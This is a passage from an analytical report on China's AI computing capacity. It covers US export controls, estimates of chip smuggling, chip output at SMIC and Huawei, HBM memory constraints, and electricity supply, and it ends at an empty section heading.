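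The effects differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

The rule also threatens planned capacity. Bankers are reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027. If that estimate is right, Chinese companies were about to rent new chips worth roughly as much as the draft state plan would spend in a year. Nvidia expects to sell the chips to other customers.

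The rule did not cause every recent shortage. DeepSeek, which has mostly trained inside China, began in mid-November to limit the length of documents its chatbot would read so that it could use more of its chips for training. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions back in July. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told reporters that a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

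### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The 90% range is from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of the 660,000 arrived in 2025, when smugglers could get Blackwell chips.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. One starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted on their way to legitimate buyers. Epoch reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling.

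The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to detect. As a simplified example, suppose half of the alleged chips, or 141,000, reached China. If investigators detect 25% of all smuggling, the total is 564,000. At 80% the total falls to 176,000, and at 10% it rises to 1.4 million. Epoch's full calculation gives a median of 530,000.

The other method starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Journalists found dozens of dealers, some selling a few hundred chips a year and others thousands. Epoch multiplies the probable number of dealers by the probable sales per dealer, then adds chips that buyers imported without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000. Epoch then averages the two methods' results, giving more weight to the diversion figures.

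The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch's estimate. Epoch bases its central guess of 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it puts the top of its range at 80% in one place and 60% in another. Two cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, reporters found far fewer chips in Megaspeed's data centres than the company had imported, but this doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China.

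The two methods agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because they share some cases. Customs records provide a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents from Malaysia alone.

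Smuggled chips have become very expensive. By the end of October 2026, mainland dealers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan ($3 million). Matching the computing power of 100,000 H100s would take about 5,000 servers with eight B200s each, which would cost 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) at that price.

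The Chinese government could afford that, and the quantity is only about a fifth of what Epoch thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. But a single buyer this large would push prices up further and draw American investigators' attention. Nvidia also wouldn't repair the machines. Chinese companies have already built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, though industry insiders say these fall far short of what developers need for training.

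### Why the totals differ

ChinaTalk's count is the most complete public estimate of the computing power available to Chinese companies around the end of 2025.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
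| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from the computing power that Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The ranges are wide, so some of that agreement may be luck.

Epoch AI's estimate for the same date is much lower, at about a million, mostly because it counts only legal imports and Huawei's chips. Those come to 1.16 million in ChinaTalk's data. ChinaTalk also counts smuggled and rented chips, and about 200,000 H100-equivalents from smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon.

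The same differences help explain why Epoch's customs data suggest that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, twice Epoch's estimate of Chinese companies' share at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and 200,000 from the smaller designers to Epoch's original estimate of one million gives about 9% of the world total.

China's official figure for the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100s if read as dense compute. ChinaTalk's figures for channels inside China add up to 1.8 million. The official figure leaves out chips rented abroad, and it isn't clear whether it includes smuggled ones.

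None of these totals subtracts chips that have worn out. Counting in H100-equivalents also gives 1.5 million H20s little weight, although ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

If ChinaTalk is right, an AGI effort inside China could draw on at most about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is slightly more than OpenAI had then, though no single laboratory could use them all.

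### Do the controls hold China back or speed up its own chips?

The price of smuggled servers is good evidence that the controls hold Chinese developers back, since companies wouldn't pay three times as much if Chinese chips were a good substitute. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also all described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint, as David Feith noted in testimony to Congress.

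The counterargument is that controls give Chinese companies a reason to build and buy Chinese chips. Jensen Huang made this case for years while running Nvidia, which stood to gain from more sales. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China, who has no such stake, agrees that tighter controls could make companies take domestic chips more seriously, but she expects this to take a while.

Some research suggests that Chinese developers adapt. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often programmers copied open-source AI projects to work on them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After 2022, Chinese researchers also worked more on methods that save computing power.

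The changes happened together, but these results don't show that the controls caused them. The study is also weak evidence about whether China can replace the missing chips, because copying a project takes almost no resources. More efficient methods do help, but American laboratories can use the same published methods on far more hardware.

Beijing's behaviour weakens the claim that selling China more American chips would keep it dependent. It turned away H20s in 2025 and most of the H200s in 2026, even though its companies wanted them and Washington was willing to sell. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, argues that Chinese leaders have already decided not to rely on foreign technology. Earlier American controls probably helped convince them, and loosening those controls has not changed their minds.

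Limits on chipmaking tools make it hard for Chinese suppliers to fill the gap quickly, however much their customers want to buy. So over the next few years, the controls will probably deprive China of more computing power than they lead it to create. That could change later if Chinese chips become good enough for the hardest work. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

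## How many AI chips can China make?

China will probably make AI chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. This rough figure is based on a September 2026 model in which Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic AI compute. More than 40% of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

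AI chips are made in three stages. A foundry prints processors on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and cuts it into rectangles called dies. A memory maker produces stacks of fast memory. A packaging company then mounts the dies and memory side by side on a densely wired base. China has companies for all three stages, but it lacks the best printing machines and has only begun to make the best memory.

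### Printing the processor

A foundry builds a processor layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer and deposit new material. Light with a shorter wavelength draws finer lines, so more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, fit into the same area.

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has kept them out of China under American pressure that began in 2018, so SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology. To draw lines finer than one DUV exposure allows, SMIC splits the pattern and exposes the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment or dirt.

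SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than N+3, and Epoch expects TSMC's processes to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030.

Chinese toolmakers do well in etching and deposition but lag far behind in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at about five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. According to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, the leading Chinese maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, says several of its machines have worked reliably in domestic factories and processed more than 10 million wafers. Those are "dry" machines, which print through air, but for the finest DUV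 layers foundries need immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer.

### China's own EUV machine

The main Chinese EUV project is in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. According to a Reuters investigation described in Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype there in early 2025. They copied parts of ASML's design and used components from second-hand machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Officials want working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

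The mirrors are a weak point in China's effort to build an EUV machine. EUV light doesn't pass through glass lenses, so the machine has to steer it with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML's supplier, Carl Zeiss, takes months to make and align them, and the Chinese institute working on a substitute still can't match its accuracy or consistency.

A second project made news in October 2026, when the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source. The company says Chinese suppliers made 90% of the components and promises a commercial product in three to five years. But the prototype's reported performance is far below what a factory needs, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). The Korean specialists Jo interviewed suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.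 The same month, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, as *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could demonstrate an EUV machine but is unlikely to have one fit for mass production within ten years. He points out in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never produced one. Factories also need special masks, coatings and ways to keep particles out, and all of these have to work together.

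Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to add many accelerators before the 2030s. Even if the Shenzhen team makes a working chip in 2028, China would still have to build the machines in quantity. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, each with more than 100,000 components and a price of $200 million to $300 million. Sceptics have underestimated China before, though. In 2025 ASML's chief executive said the country would need "many, many years" to reach a stage that the Shenzhen team had apparently already reached.

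### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Suppose the foundry averages 0.3 defects per square centimetre.

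| At 0.3 defects per cm² | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Average defects per die | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Yield | 14% | 30% |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Working dies per wafer | 11 | 43 |
| Accelerators per wafer, at two dies each | 5 | 21 |

The smaller die gives four times as many accelerators per wafer. Each accelerator has less silicon for computation, but the wafer provides about 2.4 times as much working silicon.

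Huawei could use large dies in 2025 because many of them reportedly came from TSMC, whose process has fewer defects than SMIC's. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, in breach of American controls. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies for the 950 because SMIC would have to make most of them, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) mentions the same advantage in discussing Nvidia's move to chips with several dies. Nvidia also made that move because its dies had reached the largest size that lithography machines can print.

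The formula is a simplification. Defects often cluster, and a designer can switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest, so a foundry may get more usable dies than the table shows.

### SMIC's yields and capacity

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced chips, and the most specific public figure is old. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50% on SMIC's 7-nanometre process, against 90% at TSMC. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of technology and no longer a measured length.) The defect rate this implies depends on the size of the die. A 50% yield implies 0.5 defects per square centimetre on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, but only 0.1 on a die as large as the 910C's. The table uses 0.3, the middle of that range.

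The evidence on capacity is slightly better. China made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month, in early 2026, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Chipmakers including SMIC and Hua Hong wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Unnamed sources described these goals to a newspaper, and a fivefold increase in two years would be hard even with unrestricted access to chipmaking tools.

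For now, SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors. It ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). SMIC's record revenue is weak evidence that accelerator output is rising, because its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said most of the growth came from other chips for AI equipment, such as power-management parts. In November he predicted a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until at least mid-2028.

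Production is also slow. SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If Beijing placed a large order in December 2026, the first chips would arrive around August 2027.

Analysts disagree about whether processors or memory limit China more. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity the more immediate problem for China's bid to replace Nvidia, while Epoch considers memory the bigger limit. A rough calculation supports Epoch for Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 21 per wafer, that would take about 50,000 wafers, or just over 4,000 a month,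 about a fifth of the capacity Nikkei reported.

But Huawei also needs wafers for its phones, and other chip designers want them as well. At the same defect density, 10 million phone processors take about 33,000 wafers, which could instead supply the dies for about 700,000 Ascends. Smaller designers with less influence at SMIC may well run out of processors before they run out of memory. The government could quickly get more accelerators by moving wafers from phones to accelerators, if it had enough memory for the extra dies.

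### Memory

An accelerator constantly reads a model's parameters from memory. If memory is slow, the processor spends much of its time waiting. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and connecting them to the processor through thousands of tiny wires.

Stacking makes production harder because one bad layer can spoil the stack. At an illustrative success rate of 95% per layer, a stack of eight would work 66% of the time and a stack of twelve 54%. Epoch suspects that China's largest maker of working memory, CXMT, is still limited to eight layers. The leading suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, are about two generations ahead of Chinese producers.

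The US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. In the months before, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei has adapted its chips to the shortage. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the older 910C. Huawei markets this memory as its own HBM, but Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The chip suits the first stage of answering a question, when a model processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it fetches. The 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes a second, and the chip is better for training.

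Nobody outside Huawei seems to know who makes the faster memory. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Huawei may have found a supplier that analysts have missed, or it may be using smuggled stacks.

CXMT has plenty of money. Its revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). The company reported higher yields and busier factories. High prices for ordinary memory also helped, and they give CXMT a commercial reason to limit how many wafers it moves to HBM while it is still learning to make HBM.

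### Packaging and stacked processors

China is strongest at the packaging stage. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, so these firms have experience and large factories. But accelerators are difficult to package, and a failure at this late stage wastes good dies and scarce memory. Epoch assumed in part of its model that one package in five fails.

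Huawei needs ever larger packages because it can't get much more speed from SMIC's process. It plans to quadruple the performance of its accelerators between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in 2028. The denser process contributes only about 20%, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It already uses this for part of the processor in its newest phones and reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre. Joining the layers requires machines that bond copper contacts directly to each other. China can still import most of these machines. The Dutch maker Besi made 45% of its sales there in late 2025, up from about 27% earlier that year.

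Stacking is much harder for accelerators than for phone chips because both layers must work and larger dies have lower yields. In Epoch's example, a process yields 70% on a phone-sized die of 137 square millimetres, so about half of two-layer phone chips would work. The same process yields 12% on a die of 800 square millimetres, and only one or two stacks in a hundred would work. Heat is also a problem, since an accelerator uses hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps ten. Epoch expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked processor.

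### Epoch's estimate for 2026

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate mainly on the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
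| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, and it adds up to slightly less than Epoch's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. At the extremes of Epoch's error range, Huawei's compute would reach 6% of Nvidia's.

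Epoch's total is more reliable than the figures that make it up, because The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million accelerators. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach Epoch's total, which is possible because it planned to start full-scale shipments of the 950PR then.

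The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is Huawei's reported production target, so half of the total depends on Huawei meeting it. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, since it is based on unusually high revenue at two Samsung chip distributors that allegedly sell restricted memory to China. If Downing is right that no Chinese company is making HBM in volume, the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is too high. Removing all of those chips would cut Huawei's 2026 compute by only about 14%, but it would put the forecasts for later years in doubt.

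These figures also overstate the compute available for training, because almost half of Huawei's 2026 compute is in the 950PR, which Huawei designed to answer users' queries. The 950DT and the 910C together provide about 490,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei will stop making the 910C when the old memory runs out.

Epoch counts the 950PR as half an H100, but some press accounts rate it higher. Tom's Hardware places it between the H100 and the H200. The difference is probably due to the number format. The 950PR performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which equals the H100's speed for 8-bit operations, but only 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

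### Could output catch up by 2030?

Epoch also estimated that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% as much in 2028. In 2028, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the error ranges, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's in each of these years.

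Epoch started from forecasts that CXMT will use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. It allowed five months from wafer to finished accelerator. It assumed Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, because other Chinese designers will want more.

The 1% figure excludes chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which China can also make without foreign parts. Adding the 950PR to the chips with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans include no chip of this kind after the 950PR, but the company could design another if HBM stayed scarce.

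Nvidia's lead is also largest when output is measured in compute. How fast a chip's memory can move data often matters more when a model generates answers. By that measure, Epoch puts Huawei at 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, again with Chinese HBM alone.

The gap comes mainly from memory in 2026, but by 2028 processor performance contributes almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much calculation per gigabyte. By 2028 it has 11 times as much memory, and its chips do 9 times as much calculation per gigabyte. More HBM will therefore help Huawei less and less unless its processors also improve.

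Output could grow much faster after 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 2 million wafers of working memory a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, seven to ten times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Other forecasts of China's memory capacity are lower, at 1.4 million wafers a month. If nothing else changed, that would reduce the range to about 8 to 13 million. Epoch had to guess the speed and memory of the 2030 accelerator, so it treats the result as one scenario.

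That scenario would also need many more processor wafers. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, one SMIC wafer yields enough Ascend 950s to equal about 11 H100s, or 13 on a 20% denser process. Making the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s would take roughly 75,000 to 115,000 wafers a month for Huawei's accelerators alone. SMIC and its partners would have to come close to their 100,000-wafer target or greatly improve their yields. The memory forecast alone therefore does not make the 2030 figure likely.

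### Huawei's faster roadmap

At a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Huawei announced that the Ascend 960 would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, with twice the performance of the 950. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the 970 should follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

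An early 960 would give Huawei more compute per processor wafer only if the chip's extra speed came from better design. The 960 and its predecessor both use SMIC's N+3 process, so Epoch expects much of the improvement to come from using more silicon per chip. The 960 will also need HBM. Its early arrival could raise Huawei's compute output in 2027, but probably by much less than the doubling in speed per chip.

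Huawei's claims about its existing products are easier to check. It says customers have installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", groups of 910C chips that work as one system. If each has the standard 384 chips, that makes more than 384,000 chips, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate that Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025.

Huawei's next system is meant to connect 8,192 Ascend 950s, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods in total. Neighbouring chips can exchange data quickly, but data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested, so software must keep the busiest traffic local. If it does, one system of 950DTs would provide about 4,100 H100-equivalents, and the whole 2026 production of that chip would be enough for 39 such systems.

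Huawei's software could improve faster than its chips. Its CANN programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, but Chinese developers now have to use them, and their bug reports help Huawei fix the tools. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so V4 is only limited evidence that Ascends can handle a frontier training run.

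### Other Chinese designers

IDC's count shows how much smaller Huawei's Chinese competitors are.

| Accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

The chips in these counts vary widely in performance. TrendForce forecast 5 million high-end AI chips for China in 2026, which seems high compared with the 2 million IDC counted in six months. TrendForce may be using a wider definition.

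Cambricon's revenue doubled to 6 billion yuan ($900 million) in the first half of 2026, and it made a profit of 2.3 billion yuan. By comparison, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips this year. Moore Threads and MetaX, two other designers, each had sales of about 1.5 billion yuan ($220 million) in the third quarter.

Among the other designers, Alibaba made the most important claim. It told investors in November 2026 that it was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to Global Times. Alibaba's T-Head M890 accelerator goes on full sale in 2026, and two successors, the V900 and J900, should enter mass production in 2027.

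If the claim is true, a Chinese training programme could use a supplier other than Huawei. It is hard to judge how much Alibaba has achieved without knowing how many chips it uses or how much of the training they do. The speech-technology company iFlytek had already reported training on Chinese hardware in January 2024. Alibaba also sells computing on T-Head's chips, so it benefits from the claim. It would be stronger evidence if an independent developer trained a leading model on them.

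A second successful designer would improve China's choice of chips more than it would increase total output. SMIC is the only domestic foundry for accelerators of this class, and CXMT is expected to supply most Chinese HBM. If T-Head gets more wafers and memory, Huawei will probably get less.

### What the chips cost

Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 (134,000 yuan) for the Ascend 950DT because Huawei doesn't publish one. A price reported in September 2026 was almost twice as high, at 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). An H100-equivalent costs about $40,000 at the first price and about $75,000 at the second, excluding buildings and networks.

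Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and provides about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar as a 950DT at Epoch's price, or about six times as much at the higher price. The 950DT compares much better on memory speed per dollar, matching the B300 if the 950DT costs $20,000.

Huawei's revenue forecast doesn't fit these prices. The company expected about $12 billion (80 billion yuan) from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Dividing $12 billion by 1.5 million chips gives $8,000 each. The 950PR and the older 910C presumably cost less than the 950DT, but if 320,000 950DTs sold for $20,000 each, the other 1.18 million chips would bring in less than $5,000 apiece, which seems too little. Huawei probably received more orders after it made the forecast, or it will sell fewer chips this year than Epoch thinks it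 will make.

The state could afford to buy all the AI chips China makes. At $20,000 each, 1.5 million Ascends would cost $30 billion, about half the yearly cost of the draft data-centre plan. At 250,000 yuan each, they would cost $56 billion, nearly as much as the plan's yearly cost. Buying them all would take them away from Chinese companies without giving China any more chips.

### What more money could speed up

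Extra money would help most where China already has the technology and profit is the obstacle. The government could pay SMIC for wafers with poor yields, compensate Huawei for selling fewer phones, or pay CXMT to make more HBM. Epoch cites forecasts that CXMT will use about 9% of its wafers for HBM in 2026 and 20% in 2028. If CXMT reached 20% now, it would more than double its HBM wafers but give up about 11% of its ordinary production, worth roughly 13 billion yuan ($2 billion) a quarter at recent prices. It would earn some of that back from the HBM.

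CXMT would still need machines to drill and fill the tiny vertical connections between memory layers. American controls cover some of these machines, so CXMT might have more wafers than it could stack. Raising yields would also take time, because engineers have to run many wafers, find the faults and adjust the process. A subsidy can pay for those wafers, and several factories can work in parallel, but each round of testing and adjustment still takes months.

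Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be faster. Epoch calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply it in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million to about 11 million H100-equivalents. The memory would cost more than $40 billion. China could pay that, but Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and SMIC might not have enough wafers for the processors.

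China can pay for new factory buildings and for the tools it can make or import, partly through the Big Fund, but it cannot buy EUV machines from ASML or quickly replace them. The Shenzhen project already has the backing of a Communist Party commission and help from Huawei and state research institutes, yet its staff still expect to need until about 2030 to make working chips. A larger budget could pay for more teams to work on the mirrors and the light source at the same time, with no guarantee that any would succeed. Even after a success, chipmakers would have to learn to use the machine.

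## Does abundant electricity make up for weaker chips?

Chinese accelerators need more electricity than American ones for the same amount of computing, and China generates more electricity than any other country. Its power supply removes one obstacle to a state-directed AGI effort, but it can't replace the chips China lacks. Power is therefore less decisive in the AI contest than several technology executives and commentators have concluded.

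### How much electricity does each country have?

China had 4,160 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). The total had passed 4,000 GW in May, when it was about 1.7 times that of the United States and the European Union combined, according to Global Times' *China ranks first globally in electricity generating capacity* (2026).

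Capacity is the most that power plants can produce at one moment, while generation is what they produce over time. The generation figures below for both countries come from The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. The figure for China's new capacity comes from The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*, and the American figure comes from Money.bg's *Китай гради мощна енергетика за победа в AI надпреварата със САЩ* (2026). The demand forecasts are from *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The data centre figures are from Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026), which uses official Chinese figures and estimates by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

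| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | about 4.4 trillion kWh |
| New generating capacity, 2025 | 543 GW | about 64 GW |
| Expected growth in demand, 2026 | 5.5% | close to 2% |
| Data-centre electricity | 170 billion kWh (2025) | 192 billion kWh (2024) |
| Share of national electricity use | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| National forecast for data centres, 2030 | about 800 billion kWh | 649 billion kWh |

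Forecasts of how much electricity Chinese data centres will use vary widely. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, published in 2025, projected that their consumption would rise by 175 billion kWh from the 2024 level, to about 280 billion in 2030. China's National Energy Administration expects almost three times as much. The two national forecasts in the table add up to about 1,450 billion kWh, more than the 950 billion that the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects for the whole world.

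Recent growth supports the higher Chinese forecast, which implies that electricity use will grow about 36% a year. Internet data services, apparently a narrower category than the forecast covers, used 44% more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). But the IEA bases its forecast on expected server shipments, while the Chinese forecast may depend on more chips than suppliers can deliver.

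### Why does the location of spare power matter?

Chinese electricity demand reached a record 1,551 GW on 14 July 2026, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). That was about 2,500 GW below installed capacity, but much of the difference is solar panels and wind turbines, which may produce little on a still evening. Without them, China had about 2,090 GW of coal, gas, hydroelectric, nuclear and other plants, about 540 GW more than the peak. The usable reserve is smaller because some plants are always under repair or short of water.

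Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have about 400 GW of effective spare power capacity in 2030, more than three times what the world's data centres are expected to need. El Español's *Por qué China va a ganar la carrera de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), an opinion article, uses this figure to argue that China will win the AI race.

A data centre can use spare power only if the grid can deliver it. If one province has 20 GW to spare and its neighbour has none, a developer who wants to build a 2 GW cluster in the neighbouring province must wait for a new transmission line. But a training cluster doesn't need to be near its users, so it can usually be built in the province with spare power.

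Inner Mongolia has one of the world's largest local electricity surpluses, according to experts cited in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), relaying Financial Times reporting. The region has 117 GW of wind power and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants. Companies have committed to build about 15 GW of data centres around the city of Ulanqab, where electricity costs about 0.358 yuan (5.3 US cents) per kWh, compared with about 0.80 yuan for industrial users in Beijing.

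The IEA reports that nearly half of US data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters. The country's reserve margin, the spare capacity above peak demand, has fallen from 26% to 19% in five years, and El Español reports that eight of 13 regional markets are at or below the critical level. In PJM, the largest American electricity market, the price of future generating capacity rose in one auction from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. Some utilities have told data-centre developers they will have to wait years for a connection.

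### Planning power and data centres together

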